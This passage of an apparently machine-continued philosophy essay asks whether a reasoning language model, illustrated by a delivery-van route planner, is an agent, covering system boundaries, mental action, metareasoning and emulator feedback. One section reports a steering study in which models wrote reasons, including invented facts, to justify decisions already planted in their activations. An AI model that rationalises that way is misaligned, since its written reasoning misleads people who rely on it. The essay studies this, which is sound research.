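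The wider boundary also works for systems with tools. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses it for models that call tools and write code. Their reasoning therefore stays inside the boundary, and only the resulting actions reach the environment. The van's planner takes one such action and stops before the next observation.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls the one-step version "degenerate", contrasts it with interaction over many steps, and describes training on single responses as lacking explicit planning. A one-step description contains no sequence of decisions to plan, but the van's planner compared two orders and rejected one within that single step, before it answered. Drawing the boundary around the run hides this thinking, although it makes clear that the planner did not interact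 with anything while it was thinking.

### The run together with the driver

If the system includes the driver, its actions include driving to C and its observations include what the driver sees on the way, so it gets plenty of feedback. For example, if the bridge is shut, the driver sees the barrier and turns back towards B.

It can be reasonable to treat such a combination as one agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent when we can predict its behaviour by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. One of their examples is a learning system made up of an actor and a critic. The actor chooses whatever the critic scores highly, and the critic tries to predict the true reward. Neither part aims to get the most reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a simpler description of the pair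 as a single agent with that aim is also valid. Similarly, the driver may only want to follow the list and the planner may only produce text, yet together they get the parcels to B and C before closing time.

Whether a group behaves as one agent also depends on how its parts are connected. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, whose votes set each country's level of pollution. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. Under one voting system, these predictions had 95% less error than assuming that nothing would change, and when the median vote won, they had 89% less. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, they were 9% worse than assuming no change. By the same reasoning, the planner forms a more unified system with a driver who follows its answers than with one who decides by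 tossing a coin.

However, we can infer little about the planner from the pair's agency, because the driver was already an agent. A driver with a paper map would also form a pair that acts, senses and adjusts. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a person in the conversation makes the combined system much more tolerant of faults. In our example, it is the driver who can see that the bridge is shut and ignore the planned route.

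| Inside the boundary | Outside it | Does the system's output affect its later input? | Can the system find out whether the bridge is open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | The transcript, the user and the roads | Yes, at every token | No |
| The whole run | The user and the roads | No | No |
| The run and the driver | The roads and the customers | Yes | Yes, by driving there |

### Agency relative to a frame

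In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem also arises outside language models. They divide a version of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions into four, and argue that checking each one requires first making a choice. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

The first choice is where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of what they act and observe with, or part of their surroundings.

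The second choice concerns the source of an action. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its own fall, but to identify sources in general, we have to decide which causes to describe. If we describe only the van planner's prompt and answer, the prompt seems to produce the answer, but if we include the chain of thought, we also find a late arrival that led to a revision.

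We can attribute a goal to almost anything. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. We also have to decide what counts as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change. The planner's parameters stay fixed during the run, so it can adapt only by the looser standard.

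The argument is more convincing for the boundary than for goals and adaptation. Whether a change in output is enough for adaptation depends largely on what we mean by "adaptation", and most concepts leave some such questions open. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may seem different in kind from the other choices, but say their conclusion does not depend on it alone. In Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's original account, even the boundary isn't entirely up to the observer, because a bacterium builds its own membrane. A text-only run builds nothing comparable, which helps explain why it has several plausible boundaries.

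Something can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both descriptions are true. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open which principles should guide it and suggest that we might prefer frames that help us predict or explain.

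Some facts are also the same in every frame. Jiang's example is a program that learns to play a video game and shrinks the screen image before processing it. Treating the shrinking as part of the environment rather than part of the agent changes some central mathematical quantities, such as the value of each action in a given state, but it doesn't change the program's behavior. In a toy problem with only one possible action, a standard analysis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under one description and only −0.5 under another, though the learner cannot tell the two apart. Similarly, the van's planner writes the same tokens wherever we draw the boundary, and a text-only run contains no new information about the bridge under any boundary that excludes the driver.

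### The sorting routine

If a transcript can be an environment, it seems that any memory a program writes to and reads back can be one too. One example is a routine that sorts three parcels by weight. It goes through the list repeatedly, comparing neighbouring parcels and swapping them if the heavier one comes first, until there is nothing left to swap.

Suppose the parcels weigh 3, 1 and 2 kilograms, in that order. The routine swaps the first two, which gives 1, 3, 2. It then compares 3 with 2, but only because its first swap moved the 3 into the middle. It swaps them, goes through the list again and stops. The routine's actions affect what it reads next, just as the network's do. If this is enough to make the network an agent, the sorting routine must be one too, which few people would accept.

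We could reply that a real environment has a state of its own, which the system did not create and may not have full information about. The bridge is open or shut whatever the planner writes. The transcript meets this standard much less well, since it contains only the prompt, the network's own text and the results of the random draws, all of which the network can access. The list of parcels does slightly better, because the routine did not set the weights and reads only two of them at a time, so it does not have all the information at the start. This requirement therefore gives us a reason to reject the transcript as an environment, but it does not justify counting the network as an agent while excluding the routine.

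Perhaps an environment must instead be able to prevent the system's choices from being carried out. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a mouse that chooses to go left or right on ice and slips the other way a quarter of the time. A transcript doesn't alter the system's choices in this way, and neither does a computer's memory when it works properly. The random draw might look like a slip, because the software sometimes picks a token to which the network gave a low probability. But developers can make the software always pick the most probable token, and the planner could still compare the routes and find the late arrival. It would be strange if this setting decided whether the planner was an agent, especially since some sorting routines make random choices too.

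A third possibility is that an environment must matter to the system's goals. Taken alone, this again favours the routine, because sorting concerns only the order of the list, while the planner's task concerns parcels, not text. But Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, which Miehling and colleagues built on, lets us test whether a system is pursuing a goal at all by asking whether it would adapt if it knew that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

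We can try this on the sorting routine by reversing its commands, so that "swap" leaves two parcels in place and "leave" swaps them. The routine starts with 3, 1, 2 and commands a swap, which does nothing. It then commands "leave" for 1 and 2, which swaps them. The list is now 3, 2, 1, and the routine goes on commanding swaps forever. A programmer who knew about the change would rewrite the routine. Kenton and colleagues conclude similarly that a thermostat whose heater begins to cool the room is not an agent by itself, but is one when combined with its design process, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently.

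Suppose the prompt tells the van's planner that the driver reads routes from right to left. A competent model would write "B-C-A" instead of "A-C-B". We can explain the change to the model in words, as we would to a person, but the routine can't process such an explanation. A programmer could add a switch for reversed commands, but that would handle only this one change, whereas a language model can respond to many changes that nobody listed in advance.

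This does not settle the matter. Kenton and colleagues think most systems trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training ends, because they no longer adapt. For the van's planner, the answer depends on the choice Abel and colleagues identified, here whether responding differently to a different prompt is enough.

Jørgensen and colleagues draw a related distinction between trivial and non-trivial agents. We can describe anything as an agent if we may give it any preferences we like, because something that is indifferent between all outcomes acts rationally whatever it does. Such a description fits any behavior, so we can't use it to make useful predictions. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its rule for making decisions would differ in at least two situations. The sorting routine follows the same rule in every situation, so it is a trivial agent at best.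 They also prove that, under certain conditions, parts with unchanging rules do not combine into a non-trivial agent, so joining the routine to its memory would not produce one.

The sorting routine shows that rereading one's own output is not enough for agency. Adapting to the driver is better evidence, but because the driver is outside the run, this adaptation supports drawing the boundary around the run rather than the network alone. To test whether the network alone is an agent, with the transcript as its environment, we would have to change what happens to the tokens it writes. For example, we might tell the model that the software will replace every 7 it writes with a 1, and see whether it starts writing the times in words.

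### Where control lies

Ordinary software also sits between the network and the world, though both of the narrower boundaries tend to hide it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides a typical language-model agent into a learned core and an engineered runtime. The core produces text, including plans and requests for tools. The runtime carries out the requests, stores memories, enforces permissions and controls when to retry or stop. The "Cartesian cut" is the interface between the two, named after Descartes' division of mind from body, although the paper makes no claim about minds. The core receives information about the runtime's state only through text that the runtime supplies.

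The paper's main question is where control lies. Control here means the mechanisms that connect predictions to actions and correct them over time. It is endogenous when the learned model exercises it and exogenous when outside software or people do. Brains keep prediction, memory and the choice of action closely connected, while a language-model agent has to pass everything through a narrow channel of text.

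In a text-only run, the model has considerable control over its own deliberation. It can check a time, try another order, or stop by producing an end-of-text token. The software mostly draws the tokens and enforces a length limit. But only the driver controls the van. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes systems of this kind as bounded services, which plan or check things for people who keep the authority to act. Such a service can still affect what happens by shaping people's beliefs and the options they consider. A driver who stops checking the planner's routes has in practice given up much of their control over the van, even though the planner can't drive.

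The runtime matters more in a tool loop. The same model can be reliable or unstable depending on how the runtime formats prompts, stores memories and handles retries. A test of such a system therefore measures the model and the runtime together, and the runtime may cause a poor result.

The division of control can also change as developers train models on the results of using tools. The models learn to make decisions about tools, stopping and recovery that the runtime used to make. Users may see a single agent before and after this change, so we cannot tell from a product's name or appearance which part is in control.

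### When the boundary moves during an argument

Words such as "the model" and "the system" make it easy to change the boundary without noticing. For example, someone might argue that the van's planner both receives feedback, because it reads what it wrote and changes course, and acts on the world, because the parcels arrive on time. But the first claim places the transcript outside the planner, while the second places the driver inside it. If the system includes the driver, it does act on the roads and receive feedback from them, but then the conclusion is about the planner and driver together.

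The same mistake can support a denial of agency. A sceptic may treat the transcript as outside the planner and argue that the planner never revised its plan, because the network only produced tokens and the revision exists only in the transcript. The sceptic may then treat the transcript as part of the planner and argue that the planner received no feedback, because the transcript is just its own working.

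We can catch the shift in what "it" refers to by replacing the word with a list of parts. "The network read what the network and the software had written" and "the network, the software and the driver delivered the parcels" are both reasonable, but they have different subjects, so they don't combine into a claim about one agent.

We can also extend the boundary back in time to include the process that created the system. Kenton and colleagues' thermostat counts as an agent only if we do. Someone who credits the planner with goals because its developers had them is extending the boundary in the same way. They must then either include the developers when judging everything else about the planner or find evidence of goals in the planner itself.

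## Whether a reasoning step is an action

Before answering, the van's planner generates an order, calculates that the van would reach C too late and generates another order. If a dispatcher did this at her desk, we would say that she had done several things before she picked up the phone. Philosophers call such things mental actions. Deciding and trying to remember are mental actions, but a tune popping into someone's head is not, because it merely happens to them. The planner acts many times before it sends an answer if its steps are like the dispatcher's, but has not yet acted if they are like the tune.

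### Thoughts that arrive by themselves

Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, argues that very little of thinking is action. A person acts when she sets her mind to a problem, concentrates on it or clears her head. The thoughts that follow come through what he calls "the natural causality of reason", and she can only wait for them. They are ballistic, like a thrown ball, because her will no longer guides the process once she has started it.

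The argument depends on what determines the content of a thought. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) quotes Strawson's example of a person who decides to think of something, anything at all, and finds that what comes to mind is that swifts spend their lives in flight. The person set out to produce a thought but didn't choose that one, and couldn't have chosen it beforehand without already thinking it. Strawson takes the same view of most decisions. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd, 2014) quotes him calling the step from reasons to a choice a "distinctively rational reflex", although he allows that people sometimes actively commit themselves to what they have decided.

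The planner's transcript contains an arrival at 17:10 and a closing time of 17:00, and the next tokens give a new order for the stops, A-C-B. On Strawson's view, this thought would not be an action even if a person had it. At most, she would have prepared for it by turning her mind to the problem. In the planner's case, the user did the preparation by writing the prompt.

The planner may also seem to set the stage itself when it writes a line such as "let me try the other order". But the model generates that line the same way as the arithmetic, one token at a time. Strawson's distinction requires an act of will behind the stage-setting but not behind the thoughts that follow, and nothing in the text shows where that act would occur.

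Strawson also relies on how thinking feels to him, which is mostly like waiting. Seli doubts that this feeling is independent evidence, because beliefs about agency can change the feeling of agency. People usually perceive the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. In an experiment by Lynn and colleagues that Seli describes, this shortening was weaker in people who had first read essays against free will, which suggests that they felt less in control. Evidence from feeling is even harder to get for a language model, because it learned phrases such as "let me try" from people's writing and could produce them whether or not it felt anything.

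Seli's main objection is that Strawson requires too much control. Someone divides 1,216 by 8 because she doesn't already know that the answer is 152. If she had to intend that exact thought in advance for her reasoning to count as an action, no calculation worth doing would count. This seems right, but part of Strawson's point still stands, because she chose only to do the division, not that the answer would be 152.

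### Settling the question

Alfred Mele accepts that people rarely intend a particular decision before they make it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems to be a problem for the standard theory of action. If deciding on A-C-B is intentional only when one already intends to decide on A-C-B, one would have to make up one's mind before making up one's mind. Mele's solution is that the thinker intends to settle a question, here which order to use, so the act is intentional under the description "making a decision". Deciding on A-C-B in particular is then an unintentional action, but only in the sense that the woman who turned on the light unintentionally alerted the burglar.

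Mele treats memory in a similar way. His *Mental action* (2009) discusses thinking of seven animals whose names begin with "g". Strictly speaking, one cannot try to think of them, but one can try to bring it about that one does, for instance by keeping one's attention on the task and silently counting the names so far. One does the attending and counting, but the names come to mind by themselves.

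This fits the planner's text rather well. The planner continues after its first draft fails and stops once it has an order that meets both closing times, as we would expect if it were trying to settle the question. But a simple search program also tries routes until one satisfies its constraints. This behaviour may be enough for the planner to have a goal by Dennett's test, but most supporters of the standard theory also require an internal state with the right content. Stopping at the right place doesn't establish that the planner has such a state.

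Shepherd raises another problem for Mele's solution. The intention to settle a question is open-ended, so it is hard to see how it could guide someone to one decision over another. A basketball player who intends to take a hook shot knows what success looks like while he is shooting, but a player who intends to decide whether to shoot does not yet know what he is aiming at.

Shepherd argues that deliberating is a skill, like dancing. An improvising dancer's movements come from her intention to dance and her attention to the music, even though she doesn't plan each one. Similarly, a skilled deliberator knows how to imagine, compare and test options, and attends to whatever bears on the problem. When she recognises that a plan is good enough, her intention to settle the question produces a decision, which takes its content from that plan. Shepherd contrasts this with a system that combines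 ideas at random, which might produce every relevant thought but would only be mind-wandering.

To apply the account to the van, we look at what makes the planner commit to a plan. Once it has worked out that the van reaches C at 16:50, it still has to check that the van can reach B before B closes at 18:00. If it makes this check and then stops, its stopping appears to depend on whether the plan is good enough. We can test this by moving B's closing time to 17:15, so that A-C-B fails too. If the planner still stops at A-C-B, it was only accepting its second draft out of habit.

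### Answering a question for oneself

Pamela Hieronymi thinks that we control our minds differently from our arms. We can raise an arm for almost any reason, including to win a bet, but we cannot form a belief that way. If the dispatcher were offered £100 to believe that the van reaches C at 16:50, she might say that she believed it, but the money would not help her believe it, because it is not evidence about the van. *Controlling Attitudes* (2004) argues that the same is true of intentions, so that one "can no more intend at will than believe at will".

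We instead have evaluative control, the ability to form and revise our take on things. We exercise it whenever we settle for ourselves whether something is so or whether to do something. Hieronymi counts this as agency although it isn't voluntary. On her view, the dispatcher is active when she concludes that A-B-C is too late, and she doesn't need a prior intention to reach a conclusion. The view therefore avoids Mele's problem of finding the right intention, and Strawson's observation about waiting for thoughts to come is no objection to it. In *Responsibility for Believing* (2008), Hieronymi notes that although people cannot believe at will, we hold them responsible for their beliefs, for example when we criticise them for believing something without justification.

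The reordering of the stops looks like a good example of evaluative control, since the planner changes its answer to "which order?" because of what it has worked out about C. But the planner would need to hold a view on the question, and producing text doesn't by itself amount to holding one. A model can write "the van reaches C at 16:50" as a supposition, as a line in a story or because a user has told it to. We would have better evidence that the planner had concluded that A-B-C is late if the rest of its output depended on that conclusion. For instance, it might warn the driver against changing back to the first order, or recommend A-B-C after all on learning that C had extended its hours. If the 17:10 figure affected nothing beyond the next line, it would be hard to call it the planner's view.

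### Computing an answer and carrying it out

Engineers and people who write about AI risk have defined what counts as an action for practical reasons. Holden Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by what a program does with its result. Both kinds of program calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent executes the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thinks it is a mistake to describe such a program as wanting anything, and says programmers can usually separate the calculation from what the program does with the result.

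The van's planner is a tool by this standard, however long it deliberates. Its whole chain of thought is part of the calculation, and its answer displays the result. If a developer connected the same model to a self-driving van, it would become an agent even though its reasoning stayed the same.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen quotes Karnofsky's definition and replies that the calculation already contains actions. A network can select which parts of its input to process further, when to consult an outside memory and how much computation to use. These choices affect the quality of the result, and the methods that teach a system to act in the world can also teach it to make them well. Branwen concludes that a system free to make these choices will tend to be more intelligent than one that isn't, so people trying to build the best tool will end up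 with something more like an agent.

Branwen and Karnofsky are partly talking about different things. Karnofsky wants to know whether a program can carry out its recommendation without a person's approval, and choosing what to calculate doesn't give it that power. Branwen is right that the calculation can involve choosing among options based on their results. However, Branwen's list of internal actions includes attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. Modern language models use attention for every token, even when reciting a memorised greeting. If using attention is enough for action, a model acts whenever it runs, and calling a reasoning step an action doesn't distinguish deliberation from anything else the model does.

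*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also uses "action" for steps inside a system. Its framework, CoALA, describes systems built around language models. External actions affect a robot, a website or a person in conversation. Internal actions affect the system's memories and come in three kinds. Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory, learning writes something to long-term memory, and reasoning uses what is in working memory to produce new information and store it there.

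A CoALA system runs in cycles. It proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. We can describe the van's planner in the same terms:

| Stage | What the planner writes |
|---|---|
| Proposal | A-B-C |
| Evaluation | The van reaches C at 17:10, after closing |
| Selection | None, so back to proposal |
| Proposal | A-C-B |
| Evaluation | The van reaches C at 16:50 and B at 17:30, both in time |
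| Selection | A-C-B |
| Execution | The answer to the user |

CoALA's cycle chooses an external action or something to learn, and reasoning helps to make that choice. The reasoning steps themselves normally follow a sequence set by program code, so a step can be an "action" in CoALA even though the system did not select it from alternatives. Sumers and colleagues took the idea from older programs such as Soar, which applies stored rules and in which a change to the program's own memory counts as an internal action. The term is useful to an engineer who needs one list of everything a system can do. By the same convention, though, the routine that sorts parcels by weight performs an internal action whenever it swaps two of them.

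A reasoning model differs from a fixed sequence because its own output determines which step comes next. No programmer wrote a rule requiring the planner to check C's closing time after the third sum, or to try another order when the check failed. This raises the question of whether the planner takes a step because of what the step is likely to achieve.

### Choosing what to compute

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of it in which an agent chooses a computation as it would any other action, by weighing its expected benefit against the time it takes. Nicholas Hay and colleagues later studied choosing computations as a decision problem in its own right.

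A computation rarely has value for its own sake. It helps when its result might lead to a better choice. Write $a$ for an action, $U(a)$ for how good its outcome is, $c$ for a computation and $r$ for its result. The net value of the computation is then

$$V(c) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid r]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is how well one expects to do by computing and then choosing the action that looks best. The second is how well one expects to do by choosing now.

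Suppose the driver can take either of two roads home. The main road takes 60 minutes. The prompt lists the back road as a long series of short segments whose times nobody has added up, and at a glance the planner judges the total equally likely to be 50 or 80 minutes. Adding them up while the van waits is as bad as 2 extra minutes of driving.

If the planner answers at once, it should recommend the main road, since the back road takes 65 minutes on average. If it does the sum first, then half the time it will find that the back road takes 50 minutes and recommend it. The other half of the time it will find that the back road takes 80 minutes and stay with the main road at 60. The expected travel time falls from 60 minutes to

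$$0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times 60 = 55$$

This saves 5 minutes at a cost of 2, so the sum is worth doing, with a net gain of 3 minutes.

The planner gains these minutes without observing anything. The prompt gave enough information to work out how long the back road takes, and the planner was uncertain only because it hadn't yet done the arithmetic. Calculation can remove that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about the bridge.

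A small change to the numbers can make the same computation worthless. If the back road took either 62 or 80 minutes, the main road would be better in both cases. The planner would still learn something true from the computation, but it could not change the recommendation, so the net result would be a loss of 2 minutes. With the original numbers, the computation would also be a mistake if it delayed the van by 6 minutes.

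No system can work out $V(c)$ for every possible step, because doing so is itself a computation that takes time and may not be worthwhile. At some point it has to rely on habits or rules of thumb. A reasoning model's habits come from its training, and it may do a useful sum without representing the sum's usefulness. We can test whether a model responds to the value of a computation by giving it several versions of the road problem. If it adds up the segments when the result could matter, and skips them when it could not or when the delay would be too long, it is responding to that value. If it adds them up every time, it is following a routine, even though the routine helps in the original version.

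Metareasoning also clarifies the disagreement between Strawson and Seli. The planner can select a computation without selecting its result, just as Seli's thinker can choose to divide without choosing 152. Strawson could accept this and call the selection stage-setting, but he would deny that the result, "the back road takes 50 minutes", is itself an action. His accepting the selection may be enough to show that the planner does something, provided the planner does select its computations and they affect what it recommends.

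### Tests of whether the reasoning controls the decision

A chain of thought might look like deliberation even though the decision came earlier. Similarly, if the dispatcher had already settled on A-C-B because she likes the café near C, she could still write out a careful comparison of the two orders.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for early decisions in reasoning models. They studied the decision whether to call a tool, which is easy to score. In each problem, the model received a request and a list of tools, then reasoned before calling a tool or doing something else, such as answering directly or saying that it couldn't help. The main experiments used two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of problems, When2Call and one based on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

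They first recorded the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on these activations to predict whether the model would call a tool. The probe worked well even on activations from just before the first token of reasoning. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen case where the model called a tool above one where it did not, so guessing would give 50%. The probe scored above 90% for both models on both sets of problems, and above 95% in three of the four cases. Predictions became worse early in the reasoning and were almost perfect by the end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end more than 80% of the time.

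A successful prediction doesn't show that the model had already decided. Whether a tool is needed often depends on something evident in the prompt, such as whether any listed tool fits the request. If the user asks to play a song and the only tool changes the volume, a probe that detected this mismatch would predict the outcome well. Similarly, we can often predict whether someone will take an umbrella by looking at the sky, before she has thought about it.

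Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also changed the activations to see whether the models' behaviour changed. They took the average activation $\mu_+$ in cases where the model called a tool and the average $\mu_-$ in cases where it did not, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. The test used 100 new examples for each combination of model, direction and problem set. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed at the strongest setting. Only Qwen3-4B could also run with its reasoning switched off.

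| Model and problems | Reasoning | Tool call abandoned | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

In a control test, a similar change in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not alter any decisions. The effect therefore seems specific to tool calls and not a result of disturbing the model in general.

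When the push succeeded, the models often wrote reasons for the new decision. One user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Without the push, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With the push, it noted the same mismatch but treated the volume control as a way to play the song, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning changed in the 62 tool calls that the push added for Qwen3-4B on When2Call. They agreed on 58 cases, classifying 53 as supporting the decision with invented facts or assumptions and 5 as mentioning an obstacle and then dismissing it on weak grounds.

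Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode a choice before they deliberate in text and that the text often rationalises it. Their evidence is strong for an early influence but weaker for the claim that the text makes no difference, partly because they kept applying the steering vector while the model wrote, even though they had derived it from activations before the reasoning began. The vector could therefore have changed the reasoning token by token, and the changed reasoning could have led to the new decision.

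With reasoning switched off, the strongest push changed Qwen3-4B's decision less often in all four comparisons, and less than half as often on When2Call. This also makes it hard to dismiss the reasoning text as an afterthought, because removing an afterthought should make little difference to how often the push succeeds. We can't tell from this experiment whether the text is part of how the push takes effect or a longer response simply gives the push more tokens to act on.

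In another example, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Qwen3-4B normally searched immediately. When pushed away from using tools, it wrote nearly three times as much, including doubts about whether the search needed a state as well as a city, and then asked the user for more details. The push may have produced the decision directly, with the written doubt serving only as an excuse, or it may equally have produced the doubt, which then stopped the search.

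We could separate these readings by swapping the texts. We would give the model reasoning that it wrote under the push and let it continue without the push. If it asks for the state, the text was enough to change the decision. We would also apply the push to the model while it continues from its normal reasoning. If it searches for the salon anyway, the text can outweigh the push. Silver and colleagues intervened on the text in a similar way when they planted errors in models' reasoning, although they wanted to find out whether models would correct them.

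Other research is mixed. In work that Esakkiraja and colleagues review, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models can rely on cues in a prompt that their explanations never mention, and Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models' drafts are faithful in some respects but not others. A chain of thought may therefore control one decision and merely accompany another, so we can't settle the question for all reasoning models at once.

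The text may matter more for the van than for the salon, because it is often obvious whether a tool fits a request, but the model has to add several numbers to find out that the van reaches C at 17:10. We could train a probe on thousands of delivery problems and see when it can predict the final order. If it can predict the order only after the model has written the late arrival, the written sum probably contributed to the decision. If it can predict the order before the model writes anything, the model must have compared the routes while processing the prompt. In that case the planner may still have deliberated, but in its activations, and the steps we can read are a poor guide to how it did.

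### A step that matters and a step somebody takes

If we replaced "17:10" with "16:50" in the planner's transcript and the model then recommended A-B-C, this would show that the written time affects the answer, but not that writing it was an action. A fault in the computer's memory could make the same replacement and have the same effect on the answer without anyone acting.

An action can also fail to affect the answer. A dispatcher who checks her sum and gets the same total has done something, although her recommendation would have been the same without the check. Experiments that change or remove steps can therefore show which steps affect the answer, but not which steps are actions.

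Philosophers have faced a similar gap in bodily action. In Davidson's example, a climber's desire makes him let go without his acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that one family of solutions requires the movement to be sensitive to what the situation demands. The climber's movement doesn't meet this requirement, because his fingers would have slipped in the same way if the rope had been stickier or if a safety latch had made letting go useless. Harry Frankfurt similarly proposes that an agent guides an action while it is happening, so looking only at what set it off isn't enough.

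We can look for the same sensitivity in the planner's reasoning. If both addresses stay open until midnight, the planner has little reason to compare the arrival times with the closing times. If the prompt gives one drive in hours and another in minutes, the planner has to convert them before adding. A planner that takes either step when the task calls for it and skips it otherwise has some control over its steps. The versions of the road problem test whether it has the same control over the decision to keep calculating.

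Sensitivity to the situation isn't quite enough to make a step an action. Sweating responds to heat and serves a need, but it isn't an action in the way that fanning oneself is. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher John Gibbons adds that an active thinker is moved by seeing something as a reason, and he applies this to thought as well as bodily movement. By this standard, the late arrival must do more than cause the planner to try another order. The planner has to treat it as a reason to do so, and whether the planner can do that brings back the question of whether a language model has beliefs.

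Frankfort (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis that when people deliberately think in words, they are speaking to themselves, usually silently. If so, the line between mental and bodily action is much less sharp than it seems. It is less sharp still for a reasoning model, which produces its reasoning and its answer by the same process and in the same medium. Anyone who counts giving the answer "A-C-B" as an action, but not writing "17:10" in the reasoning, would have to rely on what happens to the text afterwards, since only the answer goes to a driver. That is a good reason to call the answer an external action, but not to think that the planner controls only the answer.

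However, calling a step an action presupposes an agent. It would be circular to argue that the planner is an agent because it performs mental actions, and that its steps are mental actions because an agent performs them. The sensitivity tests partly avoid this circularity, since we can run them without first deciding whether the planner is an agent. But they only measure how the steps respond to the task, and we still need an account of agency to say whose steps they are. Dung's account allows us to describe the recalculation as something the planner did, while Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account requires us to describe it as a process the user started, even if every line of it controls the answer.

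## Whether simulated consequences are feedback

The planner changed its route before the van left the depot because it calculated, from its own draft and the driving times in the prompt, that the van would reach C late, at 17:10. An engineer would normally expect a controller that corrects itself like this to have a sensor, but the planner had none. Whether the calculated arrival time counts as feedback depends on whether feedback has to come from the thing a system is trying to affect, or only has to help correct what the system does.

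### Sensor signals and predicted signals

Control engineers use "plant" to mean whatever they are controlling. When a brain moves an arm, the plant is the arm. *The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) describes two traditional ways to control a plant. Feed-forward control is largely open-loop, like the boiler on a timer. Feedback control is closed-loop, like the thermostat, and the feedback is whatever signal the plant's sensors produce.

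By this standard, the van's planner is a feed-forward controller. Its plant is the driver, the van and the roads, and the dashboard clock could be a sensor. The planner sends a route and stops before the clock can show anything useful.

Grush describes a further option, which uses a forward model that Grush calls an emulator. The emulator takes the same commands as the plant and produces the same signal, or nearly the same. The controller sends it a copy of each command, and it returns a prediction of what the sensors would register. Grush calls this prediction "emulator feedback".

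The planner acts as both controller and emulator in one stretch of text. It proposes A-B-C by working from a goal to a route, as a controller does. It then adds up the driving times to predict the route's results, as an emulator does, so in these terms the 17:10 arrival is emulator feedback.

A prediction can also come sooner than a sensor's signal. Signals from a limb take time to reach the brain, so an emulator can help control fast movements. The planner predicts the van's late arrival before 15:00, but the driver could report it only at 17:10, after C had closed.

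However, an emulator can go out of date. Belts loosen, gears wear and limbs grow, so the same command produces a different result. Grush concludes that the system must keep monitoring the body or machine it controls and adjust the emulator to match. Even on this theory, then, predictions stay accurate only if the system also receives signals from sensors.

### The case for counting predictions

Grush thinks that the brain uses the same emulators to perceive and to imagine. His model for this is the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something from noisy measurements. For a single quantity that we can measure directly, it works like this:

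$$\hat{x}_t = \hat{x}_t^- + K\,(z_t - \hat{x}_t^-)$$

Here $\hat{x}_t^-$ is the predicted value, $z_t$ is the measurement and $\hat{x}_t$ is the corrected estimate. The gain $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the difference between the measurement and the prediction to accept. Suppose the planner expects the van to be at A at 15:40, and the driver gives a rough arrival time of 15:50 in a message. With a gain of 0.5, the new estimate is 15:45. The gain should be higher if the driver's watch is reliable, and lower if the watch is unreliable but the traffic is predictable.

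The estimate equals the measurement when the gain is 1, as in ordinary feedback control, and depends on prediction alone when the gain is 0. On Grush's theory, the gain is 0 when people imagine moving. The brain ignores signals from the body, holds back the commands to the muscles and drives the emulator instead. The controller still receives a signal and responds to it in the usual way, which is a strong reason to call that signal feedback.

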